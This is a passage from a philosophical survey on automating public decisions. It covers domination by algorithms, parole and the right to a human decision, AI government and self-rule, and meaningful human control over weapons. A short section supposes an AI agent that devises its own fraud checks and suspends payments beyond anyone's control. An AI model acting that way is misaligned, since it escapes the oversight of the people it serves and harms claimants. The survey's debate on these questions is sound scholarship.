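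Sparks and Jayaram accept that many republicans would want more than this. They imagine a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. If customers have no influence over the bank's officials, cannot contest a refusal and could not all accept the reasons for it, the algorithm just transmits the bankers' will. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, similarly conclude that algorithms in ride-hailing and food delivery can sustain the domination of workers by a company's owners and managers. On this second answer, then, a public system can escape the objection if citizens control it as they control good laws.

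Lovett's point also holds only if the rules are known and stable. If the ministry can retrain its system overnight, it can change what counts as good cause for missing a medical examination, possibly without anyone outside noticing. A prejudiced reviewer affects one caseload, whereas whoever controls the system can alter all 100,000 decisions at once. Without outside control, automation would replace many minor dominators with a much more powerful one.

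### Domination without a dominator

Sparks and Jayaram also consider whether domination can exist without anybody's will. They take this idea from *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), in which Gädeke imagines a man with a gun in a park at twilight. If the capacity to interfere were enough for domination, he would dominate everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he threatens, domination is no different from interference.

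Gädeke's solution is that power counts as domination only if social norms and practices sustain it. In a society that punishes mugging, the man has only a lucky opportunity, which disappears when help arrives. In a sexist society that tolerates the mugging of women, he dominates the women he has noticed. He could rob the men too, but he would not get away with it. Even when no mugger is around, the women suffer what Gädeke calls systemic domination, because the norms still deny them equal standing. Pettit disagrees about the ordinary criminal, and maintains in his 2026 paper that a mugger can dominate through a chance opportunity.

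Suppose the agency trained its system on 20 years of decisions in which reviewers believed claimants with broken legs more readily than claimants with panic attacks. Even if all the reviewers left, people with mental illness would still count for less. Sparks and Jayaram concede that if Gädeke is right, republicans have no special reason to favour automation, and they fall back on their argument from equality. That argument does not help these claimants much, since a system with no bad faith of its own can still repeat the reviewers' prejudice.

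They also slightly misread Gädeke as showing that systems can dominate people. She writes that the system itself has no power beyond that of the people acting within it. Systemic domination comes from the everyday conduct of many "peripheral agents", who sustain the norms without dominating anyone themselves. At the agency, these would include the engineers who reused the old decisions and the managers who saw nothing odd in the results. They could also correct the pattern, and one program may be easier to correct than the habits of a staff of reviewers.

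In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Kolodny replies that Gädeke has described social hierarchy, not domination, since systemic domination has no dominator. Icardi defends Gädeke with the example of an unemployed woman, who can object to her low position even though no particular employer has power over her. Whether the problem is called domination or hierarchy, removing the reviewers does not answer the complaint of the claimants with panic attacks.

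### The people above the machine

Lechterman's imaginary algocrat makes nobody a social inferior because no person controls it, but actual systems have owners and operators. Müller (2023), in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, grants that automation seems to dissolve the complaint about inferiority, since people can hardly be the social inferiors of an algorithm. She argues that the complaint survives because some people still exercise power over others. Whoever deploys the system keeps that power, although automated rules make it more predictable and less discriminating and limit how it can be used.

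The comparison with inherited law is weaker because a software company can update its system. Dead legislators are harmless partly because they cannot amend their statutes. Kolodny's theory also explains why the company's position matters even if it never looks at a claimant's file. On his theory, people can be inferior because someone has more power than they do, and a company that shapes 100,000 decisions has far more influence over their society than any claimant does.

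The reviewers lose their own authority over claimants, which is a gain for anyone who dreaded the interview. The gain is smaller if the reviewers were mostly carrying out the ministry's policy.

### Machines that make plans

The republican case for automation depends on the system having no will. Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge in a footnote that highly advanced AI might have something equivalent to a will, but in 2022 they considered this possibility remote from their concerns. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, report that AI development increasingly relies on systems that exercise some degree of agency. They define agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents.

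Pettit defines an agent broadly, as any system that can reliably bring about some goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of those circumstances. He distinguishes agents that make plans, such as a local council that works out how to reduce whatever dangers arise, from agents that only follow them, such as lifeguards with a drill for each of a few emergencies. Either kind can dominate people, and the lifeguards would do so if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

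Pettit draws this distinction to describe human groups, but his definition doesn't exclude software. A red-light camera barely fits it. An AI agent looks much more like the council if the ministry tells it to reduce fraud and it devises its own checks, demands documents and suspends payments. If nobody could control that agent, claimants would be in the same position as the kind master's slaves, however well it treated them.

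Pettit adds that a dominator must be aware of its power to interfere. If awareness requires only that a system can represent what it can do, an AI agent that lists suspending payments among its options meets the requirement. If awareness requires consciousness, it is much harder to say whether an AI meets it. On Kolodny's theory, even an AI with a will could not be anyone's superior, because it would not be a natural person. People would have to direct a complaint about inferiority at the humans behind the AI. Gädeke treats status as a practice between humans and sets aside overwhelmingly powerful non-human beings, such as a deity or an alien.

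This creates a dilemma for Sparks and Jayaram. A program that follows a fixed table of rules has no will, but it cannot judge whether a cancelled bus is a good cause. The better a system is at making such judgments in new situations, the less obvious it is that no one is exercising discretion.

### An automated border

In *Dehumanising Borders*, Branford (2026) applies relational equality to borders, starting with those run by people. Germans need a full visa for only 16 of 54 African countries, while citizens of all 54 must go through Germany's visa process. Germany rejects about 22% of African applicants and about 2% of North Americans and Australians. Officials apply narrow criteria strictly and often explain a refusal only by repeating the published list of grounds. Branford concludes that such borders don't treat migrants as moral equals.

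Giving each applicant proper attention would take an enormous amount of work, so AI looks promising. It could assess any number of people at once, apply the same criteria to every nationality and consider more of each person's circumstances than an officer has time to. Rich countries could share it with poorer ones.

Branford nevertheless rejects AI borders, partly because of faults in the systems, such as biased training data and reasoning that nobody can inspect. But he argues that the border would still be objectionable if engineers fixed the bias. If feudal lords had left decisions about their serfs to the weather, wild animals or dice, the serfs would not have become their equals. The lords would only have replaced a relationship they ought to have mended with something that cannot relate to anyone. Branford thinks a state does the same when it hands control of its border to AI, usually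 without consulting the migrants.

The lords' conduct is objectionable because they alone chose the dice and could put them away again, not because they used dice. Sparks and Jayaram, drawing on Kolodny, suggest that a lottery may be the right way to run a military draft, because everyone then has equally little influence over the result. In Branford's account of the border, the relationship is between migrants and the citizens on whose behalf the state acts, so it could remain after AI replaced the border officers. He allows that AI might only obscure it. He considers his argument strongest against fully automated borders, and would judge narrower uses, such as catching officers' mistakes, case by case.

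Migrants also have no vote on the rules of the border, so an automated border would fail Sparks and Jayaram's own test of whether a system does more than transmit its makers' will. A border run by human officers fails it too, so the choice between them depends on other things, such as which is more likely to give a refused applicant a reason they can act on.

### When automation reduces domination

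Citizens cannot win every public decision, so Pettit asks whether those who lose have good reason to regard the result as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile or indifferent will. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system can meet this standard if citizens have equal influence over its rules, can contest its decisions and could all accept the reasons behind them.

**Equal influence.** Representatives whom citizens elect with equal votes, or people acting under their authority, must put the system in place. At the agency, parliament would have to control what counts as good cause, and neither the ministry nor its supplier could change it quietly. Equal votes may not be enough. Kolodny's formal test of equal influence is whether citizens would have an equal chance of casting the decisive vote if every pattern of votes were equally likely. He admits that a gerrymandered country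 could pass this test. Claimants with panic attacks could have equal influence in this sense and still lose every time.

**Contestability.** Pettit therefore requires that individuals and groups be able to challenge decisions, so that the majority does not dominate them. Sparks and Jayaram would allow appeals to a person or to another automated system. They admit that appeals to a person bring discretion back, but still see a benefit in automating the first decision, because it has consequences even if someone later reverses it. An automated appeal keeps discretion out, but if both systems learned from the same old decisions, the second would probably repeat the first one's mistake about panic attacks, and the right to appeal would be worth little.

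**Reasons all can accept.** Sparks and Jayaram think designers can restrict a system to acceptable factors more reliably than anyone can restrict a person. But a list of permitted factors does not guarantee that unacceptable ones have no influence. Branford notes that visa requirements can apply to everybody and still predictably exclude particular nationalities, because they act as proxies for national origin. The agency could delete every diagnosis from its files and still refuse the same people because of their prescriptions. It would have to check the decisions as well as the inputs, for instance by taking claimants who missed an examination and comparing refusal rates between those with physical illnesses and those with mental illnesses.

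Pettit accepts human discretion under these same three conditions, among others. If he is right, well-controlled reviewers do not dominate claimants either, and automating their work makes nobody freer in principle. Sparks and Jayaram are then left with a practical argument. Pettit also requires officials whom people have good reason to trust, and such trust is hard to secure, especially in the police. Automation reduces the need to trust reviewers, but claimants must still trust the people who build and update the system, whom they are much less likely to meet.

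## Philosophical arguments on what is owed to a person who is judged

Suppose a prisoner named Daniel has served eight years of a twelve-year sentence for robbery and applies for parole. The law allows his release only if he no longer poses a serious risk to the public. Daniel robbed to pay for drugs, he started using them again last year, and he would have nowhere to live if released. The state uses an AI system to decide, and it refuses him for those reasons, as a human parole board would have. The system is unbiased and the refusal is correct. Daniel will spend the same time in prison whether the AI or a board decides, so it isn't obvious what he could complain about.

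European law has offered some protection against fully automated decisions for decades, but *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) finds little in the history of that protection to explain its purpose. Philosophers and legal scholars have suggested four things that Daniel might be missing: recognition from another person, a judge who could be in his position, attention to his own case, and an explanation.

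### Recognition

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that handing such decisions to AI degrades human dignity even when the AI and human experts would agree. Dignity is a vague word, and Huq cites a survey that found five meanings in U.S. Supreme Court opinions alone. Susienka's argument depends on a narrower idea that the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which everyone deserves simply as a human moral agent. A judge shows this respect by bearing the moral weight of a decision, which means endorsing the decision for this particular person while appreciating what it will do to their life.

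To refuse Daniel parole, the members of a parole board would have to look at him and decide to send him back to his cell. If a clerk relays the AI's refusal, no person does this. Susienka thinks the AI can't do it either, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability. It also lacks the kind of relationship that gives a judge duties to a defendant or a doctor duties to a patient.

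She thinks the people who hand over the decision also degrade themselves, because they lose practice in moral judgment and stop feeling responsible for what their society does. Board members who personally send people back to prison have to keep asking whether the punishments are right. This may be a good reason for a society to keep human judges, but it doesn't show that Daniel is wronged, because nobody wrongs him merely by becoming less reflective.

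Human officials often show people no such respect, which is a problem for the argument about Daniel's own dignity. Huq points out that an official with a long queue may judge a person in moments, or dislike them, and that having a powerful stranger examine one's faults can be humiliating. An impersonal machine might protect dignity better. Susienka could reply that a careless board wrongs Daniel too, since it doesn't bear the weight of its decision. That seems right, but it means Daniel needs more than a human signature. By this standard, the disability agency's reviewers, who have 9.6 minutes per claim, would wrong most claimants.

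Susienka's standard also permits more use of AI than her conclusion suggests. She objects to officials who report an AI's conclusion without endorsing it. If a board member read Daniel's file and the AI's assessment, came to agree with the assessment, and told him so in person, that official would bear the weight of the refusal even though the AI had reached it first. Susienka also does not rule out letting people choose an AI judge, for instance because they have met with bias from human judges. If Daniel can give up a human decision without being wronged, the state owes him only the offer of one.

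### A judge who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) focus more on who judges are than on what they do, and argue that judges should be people who could find themselves on the other side of the same process. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror who could one day be a defendant has reason to think "there but for the grace of God". A community whose members judge one another in this way governs itself. Because an AI never faces trial, they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

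Daniel's board would satisfy this condition only weakly. Its members could in theory commit a robbery and later need parole themselves, but this is unlikely for a retired magistrate with a house and a pension. If the bare possibility is enough, it is hard to see how it benefits Daniel, but a stricter condition would exclude many human judges.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, raises the deeper objection that role reversal is a formal ideal serving substantive ends, which a state with AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end might be to discourage needless harshness. Citizens who set the rules for an AI judge, knowing that the same rules would apply to them, have a reason to avoid such harshness, much as jurors do. Role reversal could then be necessary for human judges but not for AI judges.

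However, citizens who set rules in advance cannot respond to an individual prisoner. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that role reversal makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Suppose Daniel's mother is dying. The board might want to release him for her last weeks, although the law gives him no claim to release. A ministry could add a rule that releases prisoners with dying parents, but anyone who met its conditions would then have a claim, so releasing them would not be mercy, which is for people who have no claim.

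Huq answers that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because nobody is entitled to it, and adds that it has become rare even in criminal justice. Daniel can still make the more modest demand that somebody able to show mercy consider his case. Similarly, someone who buys a raffle ticket has no right to win but does have a right to have the ticket in the drum, and can complain if it was left out even if it would have lost. The board would have refused Daniel anyway, but he could still complain that nobody able to show mercy considered his case, even if its decision was correct.

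### Attention to the individual case

Reuben Binns, who had proposed public reason as a constraint on algorithms, also argues that treating a case on its own terms needs human judgment. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) argues that predictive algorithms are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority comes from patterns in whole populations, while a legal judgment has traditionally drawn its authority from careful evaluation of the person concerned. If the AI places Daniel in a group of prisoners of whom 60% reoffended, he can object that the figure describes other people and that he may be like the 40% who did not reoffend.

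The board also relies on evidence about other people. It expects drug use and homelessness to lead to robbery because they often did for earlier prisoners. Huq notes that even good judgment generalises, and that governments require seat belts and vaccinations based on population-wide evidence. He also notes that designers can give an algorithm evidence about the individual. He sees no reason to assume that either individual or population-wide evidence is always more accurate.

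He finds a better version of the complaint in an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, so its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now. A friend walks past, looks at the screen and believes it is blue too. If the screen was in fact another colour, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend has reason to doubt her eyesight. Only the friend's belief depended on the screen's actual colour.

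This difference matters when officials blame someone for a past act. If nine in ten men on Daniel's wing used drugs, that figure would be the same whether or not he did, so it would be wrong to punish him because of it. A drug test result depends on what he did. Huq treats this mainly as a matter of deterrence, since punishing people on statistics gives them no reason to behave. He doubts that the person punished can complain about lost deterrence. But Daniel could complain that nobody had checked whether he did what they blamed him for. Meeting this complaint does not require a human judge, because an AI can read a drug test. The complaint also does not rule out using statistics to predict what he will do next, since nobody can observe the future.

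The remaining worry is that a system may miss facts nobody foresaw. Suppose Daniel's relapse began in the week his son died. A system that scores 20 fixed factors would count the failed test but not the death, whereas a board could ask about it. Huq replies that where the law fixes the relevant facts in advance, other facts make no difference to a human either. Huq adds that if the list omits something important, correcting it for everybody is better than having officials make exceptions in individual cases. Correcting the list helps later prisoners, but Daniel needs someone to hear about his son before the refusal takes effect.

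### Explanation

In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities prosecute and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that he lacks informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests to decision-makers, adapt their behaviour to the rules, and get mistakes corrected. She would give them a right to explanations of what the rules are, how they work in practice and what justifies them, and experts would provide some of this information free of charge. The right would apply to powerful institutions that people cannot avoid, whether or not they use algorithms.

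Daniel needs such an explanation. If he knows why the system refused him, he can join a treatment programme, look for a hostel place, or dispute a drug test that belonged to another prisoner. Without an explanation, he can only apply again and hope for a different result.

Lazar (2022) argues in *New Draft* that legitimacy requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those who hold power use it rightfully. A private letter of explanation that satisfied Daniel would therefore not be enough. Other citizens, including the many who will never apply for parole, must also be able to find out how the parole system works.

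Huq objects that states often act without giving reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court turns away appeals without explanation, and legislatures pass ambiguous laws because their members never agreed on what the words meant. A government that had to justify everything could not function. He also thinks that people supply the reasons for automated decisions when they choose the system's goals and training data. The first objection is weak against a duty to give reasons only in serious matters such as imprisonment. The reasons in the second can help show that a refusal wasn't arbitrary, but Daniel can't learn from them what to do before his next hearing.

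Huq's strongest objection to requiring a human decision is that human minds are opaque too. A board might say that it refused Daniel because of his housing when it really disliked his manner. An AI's stated reasons may also be false, but investigators can run the same file again with a hostel address added and see whether the decision changes. They can't test a board this way, because its members would remember the first hearing. The case for explanation is therefore strong, but it gives little support to a right to a human decision.

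### What a human decision would cost

Huq rejects a right to a human decision, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of it. He begins with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official eventually found the mistake. Huq accepts that the case is troubling, but argues that looking only at the errors human review corrects is misleading, because people also introduce errors. He notes that after the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply. He also reports studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them.

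In a hypothetical group of 1,000 prisoners who would commit no further crimes if released, a human board would wrongly refuse to release 200 and an AI system 150. If everyone has a right to a human decision, 50 more of these people stay in prison. If each must wait a year for another hearing, the right causes 50 more years of needless imprisonment. Daniel's complaint about recognition seems minor compared with theirs. In practice, these errors are difficult to count because a prisoner who stays inside cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble. Claims that a system makes fewer such errors therefore depend partly on estimates.

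Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves much of the detail open. Such a right would help the 50 prisoners more than a hearing would.

Huq's argument covers only part of what courts and agencies now use AI for. He was writing about predictive tools, and he thought machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. If parole depends by law only on risk, Daniel's case fits the argument well. If it also depends on whether Daniel has shown remorse or suffered enough, Huq's view would rule out using the system. Language models now answer such questions fluently, but testing the accuracy of those answers is as hard as testing judgments of "good cause" in benefit claims.

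The state could also require a human decision only before a refusal. The AI would release 850 of the 1,000 harmless prisoners by itself, and the board would consider the other 150. Those it released would gain, and none of the 1,000 would be worse off than under the AI alone. The public would be less safe, because the board would also release some dangerous people whom the AI had rightly refused. Huq raises the same problem about appeals, and adds that wealth or education may determine who appeals. Reviewing every refusal automatically would prevent wealth or education from determining whose case is reviewed.

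### An AI that listens and reconsiders

The tools Huq examined could not hold a conversation. A current system could interview Daniel, ask when the relapse began, hear about his son, explain the refusal, and reconsider it when he found a hostel place.

Such a system could give Daniel the explanation he needs, provided that its stated reasons passed the kind of test described above. To meet Lazar's requirement, the state would still have to let the public see how the system treats prisoners in general. The system would also meet most of the demand for individual justice, since Daniel could use the interview to raise facts that its designers had never considered. This holds only if such facts sometimes change the outcome. Anyone who still insisted on a human would have to explain what the human would do with those facts that the AI doesn't.

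The argument from role reversal is harder to answer, because talking with the people it judges does not make an AI liable to imprisonment. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection still weakens it as a general case against AI judges, but mercy remains a difficulty. A system with discretion to depart from the rules could let Daniel visit his mother, which would probably matter more to him than whether the decision counted as mercy. Whether it did would depend on whether mercy requires fellow feeling or only a decision to spare someone.

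The argument from recognition holds up best, because it never depended on the AI being unable to listen or explain. If Susienka is right about what AI lacks, a system that told Daniel it understood how hard this was would only imitate recognition, and she worries that people may be fooled. In her view, even an AI that could bear the weight of a decision would not have the obligations that people have to one another. This argument can persuade only people who already think that a human's acknowledgement matters in itself. Huq suspects that the wish for it is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which later generations may not share.

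If recognition matters, Daniel's remaining claim is that a person who knows his case should endorse the refusal and tell him so. The endorsement would mean nothing unless that person could withhold it, so the state would have to accept some human mistakes. Susienka limits the claim to high-stakes decisions and lets the public decide which decisions qualify. If the public included disability benefits, a reviewer would have to read each of the agency's 30,000 refusals a year. At 40 minutes each, this would take 20,000 hours, and the agency would need 13 reviewers instead of ten.

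## Philosophical arguments on the value of people deciding for themselves

Voters, legislators and officials would also lose something if AI took over their decisions, even if it decided better and treated every claimant and prisoner properly. Lechterman thought the case for democracy might then rest on people's interest in seeing their social world as something they made. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, isolate this interest with a thought experiment. A country could replace its legislature with an algorithm, written by a reliable deity, that takes in the country's current conditions and produces perfectly just laws.

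They accept that a gravely unjust society would have strong reasons to make the change. Like Lechterman's algocrat, it would create no superiors, and they doubt that an algorithm can coerce anyone. They still think the citizens would lose something, much as people do when a constitution written by the dead binds them. Kolodny thinks such constitutions are a problem only when they have bad effects, so the intuition needs an explanation of what the citizens would lose.

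### A people's moral record

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, locates the loss in what a people can accomplish together. His argument has four steps:

1. The most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or collectively.
2. Under AI rule, as under every other form of epistocracy, a people would still lack adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement.
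3. A form of government that denies a people this opportunity is fundamentally flawed.
4. So epistocracy is fundamentally flawed, however good AI becomes at identifying correct decisions, and people have a further reason to value democracy.

The first step removes objections that depend on who the experts would be. For example, critics of rule by graduates can say that graduates would favour their own class, but an AI belongs to no class. Estlund's objection is harder to remove, because knowing better does not by itself give an AI the authority to rule.

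The second step is about what a political community does as a whole. Under AI rule, a nurse could still be kind and a whistleblower brave, but the country could take no credit for its just laws. The British campaign against slavery is a plausible example of the kind of collective achievement that would be lost. Campaigners petitioned Parliament for some twenty years before it banned the slave trade in 1807, and Parliament did not abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833.

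In the same example, if an AI had abolished slavery in 1807, the British would have lost the achievement of abolishing it themselves in 1833, but enslaved people would have been free 26 years earlier. Nobody could reasonably have asked them to wait so that Parliament could make the decision itself. The argument for letting people decide for themselves is stronger when the AI's advantage is small. Suppose a parliament's own rule on missed medical examinations would lead to 1,050 wrongful refusals of disability allowance a year, and an AI's rule would lead to 1,000. A country might accept 50 more mistakes in order to govern itself, especially if those claimants could appeal. Donahue may be right that epistocracy has a fundamental flaw, but it can still be better than the alternative.

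A people can also achieve something by carrying out a decision they did not make. If an AI told a country that justice required it to take in 50,000 refugees, the citizens would still have to house them and teach their children. The citizens would deserve credit for doing so willingly, though less than if they had also worked out for themselves that they should.

Choosing AI rule could also be an achievement, since it would be difficult for a people to recognise its own prejudices and hand power to a fairer judge. But later generations would only inherit the choice. Lovett and Zuehl discuss a community whose elders make the decisions and would lose their position if they lost public support. Its members can claim rule by elders as their own doing, but not what the elders decide. Similarly, citizens who could dismiss an AI government, and regularly considered doing so, would keep adding to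 their achievements, but only by deciding whether to keep it in power.

Lovett and Zuehl also argue that if a theory treats a people as an agent with a will of its own, it is mysterious why that agent's autonomy should matter to individual citizens. Donahue faces a similar question about why a people's achievements should matter to individual citizens, since a citizen who opposed abolition has little reason to be proud of it. He could answer that citizens share in what they do together, as the members of an orchestra share in a performance, but then people who took no part seem to have no share.

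### Makers and takers

Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, approaches the value of self-rule by asking what was wrong with colonialism. She argues that colonial rule would be objectionable even if it were benevolent. If France had overthrown Libya's government in 2011, annexed the country, ruled it justly and given every Libyan an equal vote, Libyans could still object that the state was not theirs. Stilz describes people as both "takers" of their institutions, who need protection from them, and "makers", who want to see them as a common creation. On her account, people who can't see their institutions this way are alienated from them.

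In her view, citizens make a state by obeying its laws, paying its taxes and cooperating with its officials. Their interest as makers is satisfied if the state protects basic rights and most of them willingly affirm their cooperation, without fear or manipulation. This doesn't require them to be politically active or the state to be fully democratic. An AI government could therefore pass her test if the public freely supported it. Support might also grow with time, as it did in Hawaii, which voted overwhelmingly for statehood decades after American planters overthrew its monarchy. Some people would have nothing to lose in any case. Albert Einstein reportedly compared allegiance to a government to a relationship with a life insurance company.

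Lovett and Zuehl ask for more than support, because people can approve of a life that somebody else arranged for them. They hold that citizens must be joint authors of their laws, meaning that the laws result from an intention the citizens share. Each citizen aims to bring about a law together with the others and plans to do a part that fits with theirs, and most will do their part if they expect enough others to do the same. If American voters elected Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 with the shared aim of creating social security, they were its joint authors, even though no single vote decided the election. A person's authorship depends on how much influence the shared intention has, so being one voter among 300 million doesn't make it negligible.

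The deity's algorithm breaks this connection, and so would an AI that enacted whatever citizens would want if they were better informed. Lovett and Zuehl reject lawmaking by randomly chosen citizens for the same reason, because policies that people would endorse under ideal conditions do not express what they actually want. *Politics and Power. Notes on Lafont's Hermeneutics of Democracy* discusses the work of the political philosopher Cristina Lafont, who adds that citizens can keep seeing laws as their own only if they are committed to convincing one another. An AI legislature would leave them little reason to try. For example, a supporter of the allowance would gain nothing by persuading a sceptical neighbour if neither of them could influence it.

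### Authorising a decision knowingly

Enoch distinguishes two values in autonomy, non-alienation (feeling at home in one's life) and sovereignty (having a say in it). People can have the first without the second if they feel at home in a life that others chose for them. The argument from authorisation concerns sovereignty.

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that draws on surveys and social media to design policies. Its policies are so much better than the politicians' own that the politicians start to adopt them all. Eventually the citizens vote in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically. Landru still follows their wishes and values, and it can respond when their opinions change without waiting for an election.

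Slater compares this with an office assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer can feel wronged even if they would have placed the same order a week later. If the employer had told the assistant to handle such matters, the assistant would have done no wrong, but the employer might still feel that their own involvement was lacking. Slater explains this with a view of autonomy in which people must be responsible for the shape of their lives. A society needs the same responsibility for its important decisions, so it has to authorise them itself.

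The referendum weakens the comparison, because it gives Landru the broad permission that cleared the assistant of wrongdoing. Slater answers that a society can be autonomous only over a long period, so it must give its authorisation regularly. He leaves open how often people must vote, and whether they must approve each policy or only a general direction. But he insists that the public have access to the reasons for preferring a policy to its alternatives, though some citizens can study these reasons and explain them to the rest. His model for combining expert or unelected advice with authorisation is Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, which set the question that voters then decided in a referendum. An AI could similarly draft a law and leave the vote to the public.

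But informed voting takes time. If an AI drafted 200 laws a year and a voter needed an hour to understand each one, voting responsibly would take five working weeks. Most people would approve the drafts unread, as the agency's hurried reviewers approve letters. The public would have to authorise most laws by setting their general direction, and vote on the details of only a few.

Asking Landru to measure public opinion more precisely would not solve this. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that even a highly sophisticated AI process should not replace voting, partly because language models are not morally responsible for their outputs and so cannot meaningfully be held to account. If the citizens didn't authorise the policy and Landru can't answer for it, nobody can be held accountable for it.

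Slater extends the argument to courts, universities and employers. He doubts that a rejection properly counts as a university's decision if no member of the university knowingly authorised it. This gives institutions their own reason to limit AI judgment, even where applicants have no complaint.

### Judgment that needs practice

People can knowingly authorise something only if they can still judge it. Yao argues that legitimacy is something people practise. They learn to give reasons, hear objections and revise decisions by doing these things under pressure from others, and institutions develop routines for appeals and exceptions in the same way. Yao's worry that caseworkers lose their judgment when they stop using it therefore extends to citizens and whole institutions.

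Yao calls this loss "capacity dissolution" and distinguishes it from ordinary deskilling. Most people could forget how to question what a system is for even if a few specialists kept every relevant skill and a formal right of appeal survived. The loss accumulates because each successful delegation removes a chance to learn how to govern the next one.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) makes a related point about software agents that would vote on people's behalf. If their votes were combined by a fair rule, such agents might offer some of the benefits of participatory democracy for no more effort than people make now. But people cannot develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an agent, and they would miss the arguments in which they change their minds. For example, a landlord whose agent accurately represents his opposition to rent control might never hear from the tenant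 who would have persuaded him.

Yao assumes an AI that carries out tasks flawlessly, so better technology would not rebut the argument. Yao also assumes that this AI has no rightful authority over aims. The argument therefore explains what people need in order to keep that authority, but cannot show that they should keep it. It also does not measure any decline in people's ability to govern. People also practise giving reasons in families, unions and sports clubs, and only observation could show whether this preserves that ability.

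### How little most citizens decide now

These arguments all compare AI rule with a kind of self-government that few people experience. Most citizens vote every few years, if at all, and have no other part in making law. In *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, Lovett considers evidence that citizens know little about politics, interpret evidence to favour their own side, and let political elites determine their opinions. In *The Authorship Principle*, Reiter argues that representation itself separates citizens from lawmaking, even when they elect their representatives. If he is right, most citizens would have lost their power over lawmaking before an AI legislature replaced their representatives.

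Lovett and Zuehl accept part of this. They hold that people who never take part miss the value of self-government, and that permanent minorities enjoy little of it. But voters can author a policy's general character without settling its details. British voters may disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service and still share the intention that it exist. They can also organise to change it. A public that rarely uses this power has more than one that has given it up, so AI rule would take something from the present public, though less than from an ideal one.

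AI might also give people more time to take part. Black (2024), in *AI and Democratic Equality*, argues that equal participation requires a fair distribution of free time, without systematic surveillance, and of the resources people need to form knowledge. Suppose a country with 30 million adults used the time AI saved to hold 1,000 citizens' assemblies a year, each with 300 members. The assemblies would seat 300,000 people a year, or 1% of adults. If nobody served twice, about half would serve during 50 years of adult life. That would be far more practice in public judgment than most people get now.

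Free time alone would not produce this result. People have little reason to study a question if their answer changes nothing, so the assemblies would need real influence. They would also have to leave the final decision on important matters to a public vote, or the 99% of people outside them that year would have authorised nothing. And if AI saved time mainly for people who already had plenty, it could make participation less equal.

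### Which decisions people would need to make

None of the arguments for self-government requires a person to judge every case, though Susienka's argument about recognition requires a person to endorse each grave refusal. A people's moral record does not improve when one more routine disability claim is processed correctly. Joint authorship and knowing authorisation require citizens to control aims, rules and important decisions, while Stilz's view requires only that they freely affirm their institutions.

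The argument from practice requires people to judge some cases. Yao recommends giving hard cases to newcomers and giving experienced staff time to review borderline ones. If each of the agency's ten reviewers needed to judge 200 such claims a year, at 40 minutes each, they would spend about 1,333 hours in total, or a twelfth of their time. AI could decide the other 98,000 claims.

Deciding claims is partly a way of making rules, though, because a standard such as "good cause" gets much of its meaning from decisions on individual claims. The agency could send each new kind of excuse to a public panel and have the AI apply the panel's answer to later claims. If 300 new questions came up in a year, the panel would settle just over one each working day. The AI would still decide which excuses were new, so reviewers would also have to read a random sample of the claims it treated as routine.

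## Arguments about what makes human control meaningful

Each of the agency's ten reviewers signs about 10,000 letters a year, and each signature formally counts as a human decision. The people who first worried about automated weapons faced a similar problem. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but has very little control over it.

### From weapons to offices

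The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, choose and attack targets without further human intervention. The British campaign group Article 36 argued that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The phrase caught on among diplomats and scholars partly because it concerns the quality of the control, whereas "human in the loop" requires only that someone be present. But *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) pointed out that nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Without one, engineers did not know what to build and governments did not know what to require.

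In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross again urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). That week the 128 parties to the UN's convention on conventional weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

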